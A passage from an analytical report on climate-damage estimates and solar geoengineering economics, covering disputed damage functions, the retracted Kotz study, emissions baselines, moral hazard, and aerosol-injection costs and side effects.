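In principle, researchers can use the data to tell whether the damage from heat lasts. After a hot year, the temperature usually returns to normal. If heat lowers only the level of output, the economy then grows faster than usual for a while and catches up. If it doesn't catch up, the damage lasts. Researchers test this by adding up the effects of a hot year on growth in that year and each later year. But each delayed effect is uncertain, and their sum is even more uncertain, especially with only about 50 years of data.

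Some influential early work found that temperature has lasting effects on economic growth, as did Burke, Hsiang and Miguel. Tol reviewed studies that link growth to the level of temperature, which makes the effect lasting, and studies that link it to changes in temperature, which makes the effect temporary. Results from the first group differed even on whether warming does harm. Those from the second all showed harm, but the estimates differed tenfold. Results from Richard Newell and colleagues, which Tol included, show how much this choice matters. They calculated the effect of 4.3°C of warming in nine ways. Two versions, both linking growth to the level of temperature, gave gains of 3.6% and 5.6%. The other seven gave losses of between 0.6% and 2.2%.

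The spread of technology across borders is also a reason to doubt that growth effects never end, since a hot country that falls behind can still borrow what cooler countries invent. Recent work often takes a middle position, in which the effect of a hot year lasts several years and then fades. On that basis, Ishan Nath and colleagues estimated in 2024 that a permanent rise of 1°C lowers output by 2–3%. The evidence for permanent growth effects is weak, but the data cannot exclude damage that lasts a decade or more.

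### Local and global temperature

In *The Macroeconomic Impact of Climate Change* (2024, published in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* in 2026), Bilal and Känzig used the global average temperature instead of each country's own. They estimated even larger losses, without assuming any permanent effect on growth.

They estimate that each further 1°C of permanent warming reduces world GDP by more than 20%. They put the total loss by the end of the century much higher. If warming rises from about 1°C above pre-industrial levels in 2024 to 3°C in 2100, they estimate that output per person in 2100 will be 53% lower than it would otherwise have been (95% confidence interval 29% to 77%). Even with that loss, an economy that would otherwise have grown by 2% a year until 2100 would be about twice its present size.

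Bilal and Känzig measured how output changed after years when the planet was warmer or cooler than its trend predicted. In data for 173 countries since 1960, a year 1°C warmer than predicted was followed by a fall in world output that reached 14% after six years. This figure is scaled up from much smaller deviations. About half a degree of the extra warmth lasted. Bilal and Känzig therefore divided the total loss of output by the total extra warmth to estimate the effect of a permanent 1°C rise. The result was a 22% loss in this dataset and a 34% loss in a longer one for 43 countries.

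When they repeated the estimate using each country's own temperature, the loss was only about 3% per degree of permanent warming, similar to earlier results. They attribute the gap to extreme weather. Droughts, storms and heavy rain depend on ocean temperatures and moisture in the air across the whole planet, and they became noticeably more frequent after surprises in global temperature but hardly at all after local ones. Four kinds of extreme event accounted for about half of the estimated loss.

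The older studies cannot directly refute this result, because they remove whatever happened to all countries in the same year, including any harm that a warm planet does to all of them at once. But the newer method does not remove oil crises and financial crashes, so these could distort its estimate. The 173 countries share a single global temperature record of about 60 years, and a few recessions that happened to follow warm years could look like climate damage.

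Bilal and Känzig tried to rule out coincidence. They controlled for recessions, interest rates and commodity prices, and found similar results in different periods and when they left out El Niño, a natural warming of the Pacific that changes weather around the world. These checks make coincidence less likely, but they don't lengthen the historical record. The result also implies that world output per person would now be more than 20% higher if the world had not warmed since 1960. Bilal and Känzig reply that such a loss builds up too slowly for anyone to notice. That is possible, but if so, people can hardly check the claim against ordinary experience.

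Another weakness is that the projection extrapolates from small, partly temporary temperature surprises to two degrees of permanent warming that everyone can see coming. Bilal and Känzig acknowledge that their method captures adaptation imperfectly. The EDHEC Climate Institute, a research centre at a French business school, adds that a single global figure does not show which regions lose most.

### The $38 trillion estimate

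In April 2024 Maximilian Kotz, Anders Levermann and Leonie Wenz, of the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research (PIK), published *The economic commitment of climate change* in *Nature*. They estimated that by mid-century incomes would be 19% lower than without further climate change, with a likely range of 11% to 29%. They put the loss at $38 trillion a year, six times the cost of limiting warming to 2°C. They projected that incomes would be about 62% lower in 2100 if emissions were high.

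They extended the studies of past temperature by using regions within countries instead of whole countries, which gave them about 20 times as many places to compare. They also included rainfall and day-to-day swings in temperature, and let the effects of a bad year last for up to a decade. One of *Nature*'s anonymous reviewers found the work fairly convincing but wrote, "I have a hard time in believing the results". The reviewer later approved the paper.

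The Network for Greening the Financial System (NGFS), a group of central banks and financial supervisors, soon built the paper's damage function into the scenarios that banks use to test their exposure to climate risk. According to Carbon Tracker's *New NGFS scenarios represent progress on climate risk implications for financial institutions*, projected losses in the new scenarios were three times as large as in earlier versions.

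In August 2025 Tom Bearpark, Dylan Hogan and Solomon Hsiang published a critique in which they repeated the analysis with one country removed at a time. Removing almost any country changed the results little, but removing Uzbekistan cut the projected loss from 19% to 6% in 2050 and from 62% to 23% in 2100. The Daily Herald's *This climate study made a big error* reports that the dataset showed Uzbekistan's output falling by almost 90% in 2000 and some of its regions growing by more than 90% in 2010. According to the World Bank, the country's actual yearly growth over the past 40 years ranged from −0.2% to 7.7%.

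The collapse in 2000 came from a change of source. PIK's *Questions and answers about Nature study on economic damages* (2025) explains that the figures for 1995–1999 were wrongly converted at market exchange rates instead of rates that adjust for price differences. The figures from 2000 onwards came from Uzbekistan's statistical agency. One small country could distort the world total because this kind of regression minimises squared errors, so a false swing of 90% counts 900 times as much as an ordinary swing of 3%.

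A second critique concerned the uncertainty. Schötz (2025), in *Spatial correlation in economic analysis of climate change*, pointed out that regions of one country tend to boom and slump together. He found that the growth the model left unexplained had an average correlation of 0.65 between two regions of the same country. Kotz and colleagues had treated different regions as independent, allowing for correlation only between different years in the same region, where it was close to zero.

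As a rough illustration, if every pair among 20 regions has a correlation of 0.65, their average contains about as much information as 20/(1 + 19 × 0.65), or 1.5, independent regions. Less information is lost when the weather differs between the regions, but most of the apparent gain from the larger dataset could still disappear. When Schötz allowed for the correlation, the effect of average temperature was no longer statistically significant. In the original analysis, losses under high and low emissions were distinguishable from 2049, but after this change they were not distinguishable at any time before 2100. We therefore can't tell from these data how much harm warming does, though this doesn't show that it is harmless.

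Kotz, Levermann and Wenz accepted most of the criticism and posted a revised analysis. They corrected the Uzbek figures, dropped growth rates calculated across two data sources, added another control for economic trends unrelated to climate, and allowed for correlation between regions up to 500 km apart. The central estimate for mid-century fell from 19% to 17%, and the likely range widened from 11–29% to 6–31%. PIK's *Nature study on economic damages from climate change revised* (2025) reports that the estimated loss fell from $38 trillion to $32 trillion a year.

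Correcting the data was necessary, but the revision also altered the model, and Hsiang accused the researchers of "changing the setup of an experiment to get the answer you want". They replied that the extra control made the results more robust. Both could be right, since controlling for trends is reasonable. But the estimate had fallen to 6% when one small country was left out, and it was 17% after several changes made together. A figure that depends so heavily on how the analyst treats doubtful data and background trends is a weak basis for D0.

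*Nature* judged the changes too large for a correction, and Kotz, Levermann and Wenz retracted the paper on 3 December 2025. In PIK's *Authors retract Nature study on economic damages from climate change* (2025), they took full responsibility for the original oversight and promised to submit a new version for peer review. No new version appears to have come out by early December 2026. PIK (2025) told the website Retraction Watch that the authors stood by three conclusions: that climate change does substantial economic damage, that this damage outweighs the cost of ambitious climate policy, and that it falls most heavily on poor countries that did least to cause climate change.

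Schötz told Retraction Watch (2025) that the revision had not resolved his objection, because regions in the same economy move together however far apart they are. The authors replied that the correlations fade with distance, and that they had also published results with a 1,000 km limit and with whole countries grouped together. Schötz's figures for the original model support his main point. Within a country, the average correlation was 0.65 for regions less than 1,000 km apart and 0.66 for regions further apart. Between countries, it was 0.17 for the closer regions and −0.02 for the more distant ones. Worldwide, correlation fades with distance largely because distant regions are usually in different countries.

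The EDHEC Climate Institute's *Climate economics isn't broken* argues that the retraction is weak evidence against the rest of the field, and that the institute's own projections, from different data, are of similar size. It also mentions a criticism published by the Bank Policy Institute, in which the analyst Hopper argued that adding up delayed effects over many years without letting them fade probably exaggerates the damage. NGFS (2025) warned users of its scenarios about the retraction and promised a new method in the next edition, due at the end of 2026.

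### Delayed, seasonal and ocean damage

Another estimate rose in 2026, also mainly because of delayed effects. In March, *Nature* published the final version of the 2023 study of past emissions by Burke, Zahid and colleagues. The Stanford Doerr School of Sustainability's *Study links past emissions to trillions in future economic damages* reports that the new totals are substantially higher because the researchers now count more of the lasting effects of hot years. This made the estimated damage from the oil company Saudi Aramco's past emissions nearly five times as large. The researchers estimate that US emissions since 1990 have already cost the world more than $10 trillion, including nearly $3 trillion in the United States.

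The study finds that removing a tonne of carbon dioxide from the air 25 years after its release is too late to prevent half of the expected damage. That share, like the total, depends on how long the effects of a hot year last, which is the least settled part of the method.

Another refinement is to allow for summers and winters warming at different speeds, as they do in much of the world. Projections usually raise today's daily temperatures by the same amount all year. Using data from 1,659 regions, Fillon, Linsenmeier and Wagner found in *Climate shift uncertainty and economic damages* that allowing for the seasons lowered projected yearly growth in mid-century by a further 0.052 percentage points, about 16% more damage than the usual method gives. The correction increases projected damage in the northern mid-latitudes, where summers are warming faster than the yearly average, and reduces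 it nearer the poles, where winters are warming faster. If growth were 0.052 points lower each year for 50 years, output would end up about 2.5% smaller, which is more than Tol's central estimate of the total damage from 2.5°C of warming.

Neither approach covers much ocean damage. In January 2026 Bernardo Bastien-Olvera, Kate Ricke and others at the Scripps Institution of Oceanography included damage to corals, mangroves, fisheries and ports in the social cost of carbon. This raised the estimate from $51 to $97 a tonne, according to Inside Climate News' *Ocean Damage Nearly Doubles the Cost of Climate Change*. The percentage increase is large partly because the starting estimate was low. Adding the same $46 to the $185 that some recent work supports would raise it by a quarter.

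Market losses from ocean damage come to $1.66 trillion a year by 2100, about 0.3% of output in the worked example. The rest of the ocean damage includes the value people place on reefs they will never visit, which is real but hard to measure. Some of the damage comes from acidification, which reflecting sunlight would not stop. Counting that part raises D1 as much as D0, so it adds nothing to the benefit of geoengineering.

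### Losses at 2°C and 3°C

The choice of damage function can change D0 more than any of the discount rates considered earlier. In the worked example, warming beyond today's 1.4°C cost $63 trillion up to 2100, discounted at 3%. With the same economy, warming and discount rate, the cost would be about $27 trillion under Tol's quadratic curve, about $54 trillion under the DICE curve, and roughly $1,070 trillion if each further degree reduced output by 26%, the average in Bilal and Känzig's projection.

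The losses in the table are shares of yearly output or income, compared with a world without the warming. Estimates in the first five rows generally include all warming since pre-industrial times. The others include only further warming from a recent starting point, so their 3°C figures cover roughly two more degrees of warming. The 2°C figure for DICE and the figures for Tol's curves are calculated from their formulas, and those in the sixth row are calculated from a loss of 1–3% per degree.

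| Method | About 2°C | About 3°C |
|---|---|---|
| Models of the whole market economy, collected by Tol | 0.5–1.1% | 0.7–1.8% |
| Pooled estimates, Tol's quadratic and straight-line curves | 0.7–1.6% | 1.5–2.4% |
| DICE, 2024 version | 1.4% | 3.1% |
| Expert surveys, collected by Tol | – | 3.6–9.2% |
| Pooled estimates with some weight on growth effects and catastrophes, Howard and Sterner | – | 7.1–12.6% |
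| Past local temperatures, level effects | 1–3% | 2–6% |
| Past local temperatures, growth effects, Burke, Davis and Diffenbaugh | – | 15–25% (at 2.5–3°C) |
| Kotz and colleagues, retracted version as used by central banks | 15% | 30% |
| Kotz and colleagues, revised version, mid-century | 17% (6–31%) | – |
| Past global temperatures, Bilal and Känzig | about 26% | 53% (29–77%) |

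## What doing nothing is assumed to mean

An analyst has to choose a temperature whichever damage function they use. A world without solar geoengineering could abandon today's climate policies, keep them, or cut emissions sharply. D0 and the benefit of cooling the planet differ across these cases.

### Three baselines

Many damage studies, including the 2015 one by Burke, Hsiang and Miguel, used a very high emissions scenario called RCP8.5, later updated as SSP5-8.5. An SSP, or shared socioeconomic pathway, is a storyline about population, economic growth and politics. The 8.5 is the extra heat, in watts per square metre, that human activity would trap by 2100. In this scenario, coal use grows about fivefold, carbon dioxide emissions triple, and the world warms by about 4.5°C.

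Hausfather, Peters and Forster explain in *On the death of RCP8.5* that modellers chose RCP8.5 to represent roughly the 90th percentile of futures without climate policy, not the expected result of doing nothing. Energy modellers and climate scientists communicated badly, and many people came to treat it as business as usual. In the average no-policy scenario, the world warms by about 3.5°C.

Scenario builders have now dropped SSP5-8.5. Van Vuuren, O'Neill and colleagues (2026), in *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)*, set out the scenarios that climate modellers will run for the IPCC's next assessment. They judge that emissions as high as those in SSP5-8.5 "have become implausible", given the cost of renewables, the emergence of climate policy and recent emission trends. In their highest scenario, called High, governments roll back existing policies.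 Warming under High reaches 3.3°C in 2100, according to Hausfather (2026), in *The CMIP7 emissions scenarios*, with about half the cumulative carbon dioxide emissions of earlier top scenarios. Some critics may think even those emissions are too high. Pielke (2026), in *Is the New HIGH Climate Scenario Plausible?*, starts from a 1995 argument that the carbon released per unit of energy had been falling since 1900 without climate policy.

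The latest official projection for current policies is 2.8°C of warming by 2100, from the *Emissions Gap Report* that the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) published in October 2026. Fully delivering national pledges would lower this only to 2.6°C, according to Al-Monitor's *World falling 'dangerously short' on climate action* (2026). UNEP's *Emissions Gap Report 2025* (2025) also projected 2.8°C under current policies, down from 3.1°C the year before. The new Medium scenario, which freezes policies as they stood in 2025, reaches 2.9°C.

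The third baseline assumes strong emission cuts. The lowest emissions path still open would probably limit peak warming to 1.7–1.8°C and has an even chance of bringing warming back to 1.5°C by 2100. To follow it, countries would have to cut emissions by 45% between 2025 and 2035. Their current pledges would cut them by 11–15%, according to Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026).

Van Vuuren and colleagues attach no probabilities to their scenarios and warn against reading Medium as the most likely future, so anyone calculating an expected cost has to supply them. Each scenario also has physical uncertainty. In preliminary runs, Medium had a central estimate of 2.8°C and a 5th to 95th percentile range of 2.1°C to 3.7°C. For High, the range was 2.5°C to 4.4°C.

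Although SSP5-8.5 has been retired, the IAM Consortium's *Scenarios for CMIP7* says that warming could still exceed 4°C by 2100. This would now take both high emissions and an unusually sensitive climate. An expected-cost calculation should weight that possibility by its low probability, rather than treat it as certain by using 4.5°C as the baseline.

Warming also continues after 2100 if emissions do. In the Medium scenario, warming passes 3°C around 2110 and has a one-in-four chance of exceeding 4°C by 2150. An estimate of total damages through 2200 therefore depends heavily on policies that nobody has proposed yet.

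### One damage function at three temperatures

The table uses the worked example's damage function, 0.4% of output times the square of the warming, and its world output of $476 trillion in 2100. Only the temperature varies. The last column assumes that warming rises in a straight line from 1.4°C in 2026. This simplifies the first row, because strong emissions cuts would make warming peak earlier.

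| Baseline | Warming in 2100 | Output lost in 2100 | Loss in 2100 | Present value to 2100, at 3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong cuts | 2°C | 1.6% | $7.6 trillion | $65 trillion |
| Current policies | 3°C | 3.6% | $17.1 trillion | $108 trillion |
| Very high emissions | 4.5°C | 8.1% | $38.6 trillion | $197 trillion |

The yearly loss in 2100 is five times as large in the last row as in the first. The present values differ by a factor of only three because each includes the same $45 trillion from warming that has already happened. Without that $45 trillion, they are $20 trillion, $63 trillion and $152 trillion.

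The baseline also changes what a given amount of cooling is worth. Cooling the planet by 1°C in 2100 would save $5.7 trillion that year if warming would otherwise be 2°C, $9.5 trillion at 3°C and $15.2 trillion at 4.5°C.

The $551 trillion total is based on 3.7°C of warming, almost a degree more than UNEP now projects. With this damage function, the extra warming alone makes the loss in 2100 about 1.7 times as large.

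### Growth and adaptation

SSP5-8.5 combines the most warming with very fast economic growth, and both raise the estimated damages in dollars. If the world economy grows by 3% a year instead of 2%, output in 2100 is about $980 trillion, and the same 3.6% loss costs $35 trillion rather than $17 trillion. With 4.5°C of warming as well, the loss is $79 trillion, more than four times the current-policy figure in the table. Growth accounts for about half of that increase.

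After losing $79 trillion, the fast-growing world still has an output of about $900 trillion, nearly twice that of the slower-growing world before any damage.

Growth assumptions have changed along with emissions. Hausfather reports that income per person in 2100 is 10–25% lower in the new scenarios than in the original SSPs, though the population is larger. Van Vuuren and colleagues based the High scenario on SSP3, a slow-growing world of regional rivalry, although modellers found that the fast-growing SSP5 could produce similar emissions. An analyst can combine either economy with the same climate, and the choice considerably affects the damages in dollars.

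Adaptation is also difficult in SSP3, so the percentage loss there could be higher even if the dollar loss is lower. Rich countries can more easily afford air conditioning, irrigation and sea walls. A study that includes income growth but keeps people as exposed to heat and floods as they are today probably overstates the damage.

Coastal flooding is the clearest example. In *Coastal flood damage and adaptation costs under 21st century sea-level rise* (2014), Jochen Hinkel and colleagues estimated that floods would destroy 0.3–9.3% of world output a year by 2100 if nobody adapted. They estimated that building and maintaining dikes would cost $12 billion to $71 billion a year. They thought societies were very unlikely to tolerate the larger losses, so a baseline without new dikes is hard to defend. Other harms are harder to prevent, and coral reefs have no protection comparable to dikes.

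If adaptation prevented a third of the damage at every temperature, the loss at 3°C would fall from $17.1 trillion to $11.4 trillion. The benefit of 1°C of cooling would also fall by a third, from $9.5 trillion to $6.3 trillion. Adaptation has its own costs, which should be included in D0, and cooling would avoid some of them.

Van Vuuren and colleagues' new scenarios leave analysts to account for solar geoengineering and for climate damage to the economies that produce the emissions. They exclude the damage partly so that later studies don't count it twice. This exclusion matters most when the estimated damage is large. If 3°C of warming halved world output, as Bilal and Känzig's results imply, the world would probably burn less fuel than in the scenario, and would warm less.

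### Geoengineering against other actions

An analyst who compares geoengineering with inaction credits it with every benefit of a cooler planet, including benefits that the world could get in other ways. Suppose emission cuts would reduce warming in 2100 from 3°C to 2°C, and geoengineering would lower it by another degree. Together they would save $15.2 trillion that year. Geoengineering accounts for $9.5 trillion if the analyst counts it first, but only $5.7 trillion if the analyst counts the cuts first.

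A fairer measure of solar geoengineering's value is the total cost of the best plan without it minus the total cost of the best plan with it. Bickel and Lane compared it with emission cuts in this way, and Estrada and colleagues run mitigation scenarios alongside their $868 trillion baseline. Supporters can reasonably object that no government may carry out the best plan without geoengineering. The gap between pledges and the 45% cut is good evidence for this. It makes sense to report the result against both current policies and strong cuts, since a case for cooling that holds only against current policies depends on strong cuts not happening.

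The alternatives also have different effects. Emission cuts slow further warming but do little to reverse past warming. Carbon Brief's *Why tough methane cuts are crucial for keeping warming ‘well-below’ 2C* (2026) argues that keeping peak warming well below 2°C requires deep methane cuts as well as net-zero carbon dioxide targets. Methane cuts work relatively fast because the gas breaks down in about a decade.

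Carbon removal could reverse warming, but it would have to remove enormous quantities. According to UNEP's summary in Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026), five years of current emissions add about 200 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide and raise peak warming by about 0.1°C. By the same ratio, lowering the temperature by half a degree would require removing about 1,000 billion tonnes. At an assumed $100 a tonne, that would cost $100 trillion. Removal is far more expensive than cooling the planet with particles, but its cooling lasts, and it also reduces ocean acidification.

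In November 2026 the University of Chicago described a direct comparison between cooling and methane cuts by Pietro Andreoni and David Keith. They estimated the full cost of using stratospheric aerosol injection to cancel the warming from one extra tonne of each gas. That cost included deployment, deaths from sulfur pollution and the risk that future governments would give up too early. The Climate Systems Engineering Initiative's *Reflecting Sunlight May Be More Cost-Effective Than Cutting Methane* (2026) gives these results:

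| Gas offset | Typical cost per ton | Increase in bad cases |
|---|---|---|
| Carbon dioxide | about $10 | more than a hundredfold |
| Methane | about $2,000 | about tenfold |

Offsetting carbon dioxide looks cheap, but it commits the world to centuries of spraying, so the result depends mainly on the discount rate and on whether governments keep their promises. Offsetting a tonne of methane takes only about a decade. It typically costs $2,000, which is equivalent to roughly $70 per tonne of carbon dioxide, because a tonne of methane warms the planet about as much as 30 tonnes of carbon dioxide over a century. Andreoni and Keith found offsetting methane cheaper than most of the direct methane cuts they considered.

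*Temporary carbon dioxide removals to offset methane emissions* applies the same lifetime matching to carbon removal. It finds that about 87 removals, each lasting 30 years, offset one tonne of methane, and that this number hardly depends on the discount rate, the damage estimate or the emissions scenario.

The result for particles seriously challenges the usual view that emissions cuts should always come first, but it has limits. Some methane cuts, such as fixing gas leaks, cost little or save money, and according to the university's account, these should go ahead anyway. Methane also helps form ground-level ozone, which damages lungs and crops, and only cutting emissions prevents that. No one can buy a single tonne's worth of geoengineering without first setting up a programme and agreeing who controls it. Keith says that if people come to dislike the programme, "you can just stop and switch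 back to cutting methane". That works if the cuts replace the particles gradually, but if methane emissions were still high when the spraying stopped, the masked warming would return.

Some models are used to calculate the best mix of actions. In *Optimal Climate Policy in 3D* (2021), Mariia Belaia, Juan Moreno-Cruz and Keith used one to find the combination of emission cuts, carbon removal and solar geoengineering with the lowest total cost. Geoengineering started before large-scale removal, and removal later allowed geoengineering to end. Small amounts of geoengineering sharply reduced the cost of holding warming to 2°C. Henri Drake and colleagues added adaptation in *A simple model for assessing climate control trade-offs…* (2021). Their cheapest plans used all four, but the proportions depended heavily on value judgements and on poorly known costs. Both models make the generous assumption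 that a planner will follow through on the later steps.

### Whether the prospect of cooling weakens emission cuts

In Belaia, Moreno-Cruz and Keith's model, geoengineering delays emission cuts because delay is efficient. Critics worry instead that governments and companies will use the prospect of cooling as an excuse to do less than they should, which economists often call moral hazard. Hartzmark and Shue study a related effect on the price of carbon. With either efficient delay or moral hazard, emissions with geoengineering differ from emissions without it, so the two scenarios no longer share a baseline.

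If current policies lead to 2.8°C of warming and geoengineering cools the planet by 1°C, the saving in 2100 is $8.8 trillion under the same damage function as before. Now suppose the prospect of cooling leads governments to roll back their policies, so that greenhouse gases alone would cause 3.3°C of warming, as in the High scenario. Actual warming is then 2.3°C, and the saving falls to $4.9 trillion. If the programme fails, warming reaches 3.3°C and damages that year are $5.8 trillion higher than if nobody had considered geoengineering. In this case, F is above D0 even before counting any harm from the speed of the rebound.

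Experiments on individuals mostly fail to find that learning about solar geoengineering reduces support for mitigation. In *Knowledge about aerosol injection does not reduce individual mitigation efforts* (2016), Christine Merk, Gert Pönitzsch and Katrin Rehdanz gave more than 650 people the chance to pay to offset carbon emissions. Those who had learned about aerosol injection paid more than those who hadn't, apparently because they saw it as a threat. In *Does solar geoengineering crowd out climate change mitigation efforts?* (2021), Todd Cherry and colleagues asked Americans how they would vote on a carbon tax and found that information about solar geoengineering increased support for the tax.

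How geoengineering is described seems to affect people's support for cutting emissions. In *Framing of Geoengineering Affects Support for Climate Change Mitigation* (2019), Kaitlin Raimi and colleagues found that Americans who read about geoengineering as a major solution worried less about climate change and were less supportive of emission cuts. Support also fell when the text described geoengineering as disastrous, but not when it described geoengineering as a small part of the answer.

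In *Anticipating moral hazard undermines climate mitigation in an experimental geoengineering game* (2022), Talbot Andrews, Andrew Delton and Reuben Kline had one player act as a policymaker and decide whether to use geoengineering, while the others decided how much to contribute to preventing a simulated disaster. The others kept contributing when the policymaker used geoengineering. But policymakers expected them to stop, and so held back from using it even when it would have helped everyone.

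This evidence is reassuring about voters and consumers, but the worry is mainly about governments and fossil fuel companies, which have far more to gain from delay than survey respondents do. Carbon removal is the nearest precedent. Every new scenario that limits warming relies on it, and cumulative removals by 2150 range from 655 billion to 2,360 billion tonnes. The Low-to-Negative scenario uses the most. Its rapid cuts start later than those in the Very Low scenario, and it stays within its target only on the assumption that carbon will be removed later in the century.

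## What cooling would cost and how much damage it would prevent

Cooling the planet by 1°C with stratospheric aerosol injection would cost an estimated $10 billion to $60 billion a year, roughly. Estimates of the damage this would prevent run into the trillions. Engineers can price the aircraft, but the damage estimates are much harder to check because nobody has observed an economy under high carbon dioxide and dimmed sunlight.

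### Aircraft, particles and altitude

*The cost of stratospheric aerosol injection through 2100* (Smith 2020) estimates the direct cost at about $18 billion a year for each degree Celsius of warming avoided. Smith priced programmes that begin in 2035 under three emissions scenarios and aim to halve future warming, halt it, or return temperatures to their 2020 level. The cost per degree hardly varied, but the annual cost in 2100 varied about tenfold because some programmes must offset far more warming than others. At Smith's rate, offsetting 2°C costs about $36 billion a year, and the annual cost rises as long as the amount of warming to be offset keeps growing.

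Smith assumed that newly designed tanker aircraft would carry the particles to about 20 km, and that two later generations would replace them. The first generation would spray sulfate and the later ones a better particle that nobody has yet chosen. These assumptions may be optimistic. *Engineering and logistical concerns add practical limitations to stratospheric aerosol injection strategies* concludes that the range of options for a low-risk programme may be narrower than the literature implies, particularly with solid particles.

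The cost depends largely on altitude, because particles last longer higher up but few aircraft can carry heavy loads to 20 km. In 2026 a small company, Iris Aero, presented a design for an uncrewed plane that would carry about 7 tonnes to 18 km using an engine already on sale. According to company figures in SRM360's *Planes for SAI May Be Closer and Cheaper Than Previously Thought*, development would cost about $1.1 billion, and a fleet of 267 planes would cost $5.3 billion to buy and $930 million a year to fly. Each plane would fly twice a day for 250 days a year, and the fleet would lift a million tons of material a year.

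A million tons is a small programme, since commonly modelled scenarios use 10 million or more to offset about 1°C. A fleet ten times as large would cost $53 billion to buy and $9.3 billion a year to fly. If the planes lasted 20 years, replacing them would add about $2.7 billion a year, bringing the annual total to $12 billion. The company's figures leave out particles, airbases and insurance, so the new design isn't clearly cheaper than Smith's $18 billion, and its main advantage is that a suitable plane would be available sooner.

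Existing aircraft could start sooner still, as Scientific American's *Solar Geoengineering Is Possible with Existing Aircraft, Study Finds* reported in 2025. Alistair Duffey and colleagues at University College London simulated spraying 12 million tonnes of sulfur dioxide a year at 13 km, an altitude that many commercial jets can reach. The simulated spraying took place at 60 degrees latitude, where the stratosphere begins lower down, and only in spring and summer, when there is more sunlight to reflect. It cooled the planet by about 0.6°C. Each tonne was only about 35% as effective as a tonne released at 20 km in the subtropics, so the same cooling takes nearly three times as much sulfur. If harms grow with the amount of sulfur, using these cheaper aircraft would lower C but raise S.

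Some estimates are much higher. Physics World puts the cost of an earlier design by Smith and Wagner at about $43 billion a year for 1°C of cooling, also at 20 km. *Re-examining the cost of stratospheric aerosol injection* warns that engineers tend to be optimistic about projects that don't exist yet, and finds that offsetting 2 watts per square metre could cost as much as $100 billion a year. With the climate sensitivity in Nordhaus's DICE model, that offset corresponds to about 1.6°C in the long run, so the cost would be up to roughly $63 billion a year per degree.

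The amount of sulfur needed is uncertain. In *Who Could Deploy Stratospheric Aerosol Injection?*, Horton, Smith and Keith (2025) give a range of 1 million to 10 million tonnes a year for 1°C of cooling by mid-century. Samuel Hartzmark and Kelly Shue use a cost of $10 billion to $20 billion a year "at scale" in ECGI's *Cooling the planet on credit*, an article on the financial risks of geoengineering. They name no engineering study for this figure, and given the uncertainty about sulfur, it is best read as an order of magnitude.

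### Who could afford a programme

A degree of cooling would cost $18 billion a year, about 2% of what the United States spent on its armed forces in 2023. Smith concluded that a programme large enough to matter was still far beyond the means of individuals and small states. *Who could afford to geoengineer the planet?*, published by Harvard's Salata Institute in November 2026, reported similar research, which found that rogue actors are unlikely to take control of the Earth's temperature.

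Horton and colleagues are less sure that money is the obstacle, and think the largest companies and the richest individuals might be able to pay. Because the cooling has to continue, being able to pay for one year isn't enough. A fund earning 3% a year would need $600 billion to pay out $18 billion a year indefinitely.

The aircraft would be harder to get than the money. Horton and colleagues find that only about ten states have the industry to build the fleet needed to cool the planet quickly by 1°C, and that aerospace companies depend too heavily on their governments to build it against their wishes. Whether one of those states could proceed over the others' objections depends more on power than on cost.

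### High carbon dioxide and dimmed sunlight

Carbon dioxide traps heat day and night, in every season and at every latitude. Particles can reflect sunlight only where the sun is shining, so they act mostly by day, in summer and towards the tropics. A programme can therefore bring the average temperature back to an earlier level while some regions stay too warm and others become too cool.

The effects depend heavily on where the aircraft spray. Wagner told Cho that cooling only one hemisphere gives "crazy results" in the models, such as stopping the Indian monsoon. He said most researchers favour spraying equally on both sides of the equator, within about 15 degrees of it. With that approach, temperature, water availability and extreme weather mostly move closer to their pre-industrial levels. Spraying near the poles would cool the Arctic strongly but might do less for tropical countries,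 which include many of the most vulnerable.

Sunlight supplies the energy that evaporates water, so dimming it cuts evaporation and rain by more than the same cooling from removing carbon dioxide would. Dimming it enough to return the world to its pre-industrial temperature would leave the world somewhat drier on average than it was then. Peter Cox, a climate scientist at the University of Exeter, told the Science Media Centre in 2018 that injection would almost certainly cool the planet but would not prevent shifts in rainfall.

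Researchers disagree about how much the effects of solar geoengineering on rainfall would matter. *An Analysis of Climate Engineering as a Response to Climate Change* (Bickel and Lane, 2009) describes simulations by Alan Robock and colleagues in which reflecting 1 watt per square metre cut global rainfall by about 1.7% and weakened the Indian and African monsoons. A second group, led by Philip Rasch, used a different model and found a different pattern. They pointed out that the remaining changes in the monsoon regions were at most 0.5 mm of rain a day, in places that get 6–15 mm a day in season, and were smaller than the changes that warming would cause without geoengineering. Robock, who was also a member of Rasch's group, still thought the remaining changes could affect billions of people. Even if the average change is smaller, farmers would not benefit in places where the local change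 is larger.

Cooling also takes away the benefits of warming, such as longer growing seasons and lower heating bills in cold countries.

Cooling would not stop ocean acidification, because the carbon dioxide would still be there. Cooler water would reduce heat-driven coral bleaching, but acidification weakens corals' ability to recover from it. If the prospect of cooling delays emission cuts, acidification gets worse. In one of Bickel and Lane's runs, reflecting 3 watts per square metre made slower cuts optimal, and carbon dioxide reached 631 parts per million in 2105 instead of 581. D1 then includes more acidification than D0.

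### Estimates of the damage prevented

Bickel and Lane ran these scenarios three years before their paper that put a price on side effects. They used the 2007 version of DICE and assumed that a programme starting in 2025 would reflect 1, 2 or 3 watts per square metre. Reflecting one watt per square metre, about 0.3% of incoming sunlight, eventually cools the planet by about 0.8°C. They added up 200 years of costs, discounted at about 5.5% a year for the first 50 years and somewhat less after that. The table gives their results in trillions of 2005 dollars.

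| Emissions policy | Climate damage plus emission cuts, without geoengineering | Saving from 1 watt | Part of that saving from less climate damage | Saving from 3 watts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cuts | $21.7 | $7.5 | $7.5 | $16.8 |
| Cuts that DICE finds optimal | $18.2 | $6.3 | $5.7 | $14.0 |
| Warming limited to 2°C | $22.8 | $9.8 | $2.9 | $18.6 |
| Steep cuts based on the *Stern Review* | $31.2 | $12.2 | $2.9 | $24.8 |

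The headline result of over $6 trillion for 1 watt assumes optimal emission cuts, and nearly all of it is prevented damage. The larger savings in the last two rows come mostly from postponing expensive emission cuts. Someone who thinks those cuts are worth making for other reasons, such as cleaner air, should not count all of those savings as a gain.

Each further watt of cooling saves less than the one before because the DICE damage curve is quadratic. Without emission cuts, the first watt saves $7.5 trillion, the second $5.6 trillion and the third $3.7 trillion. With optimal emission cuts, 1 watt saves $6.3 trillion, but only $3.9 trillion if cooling doesn't start until 2055.

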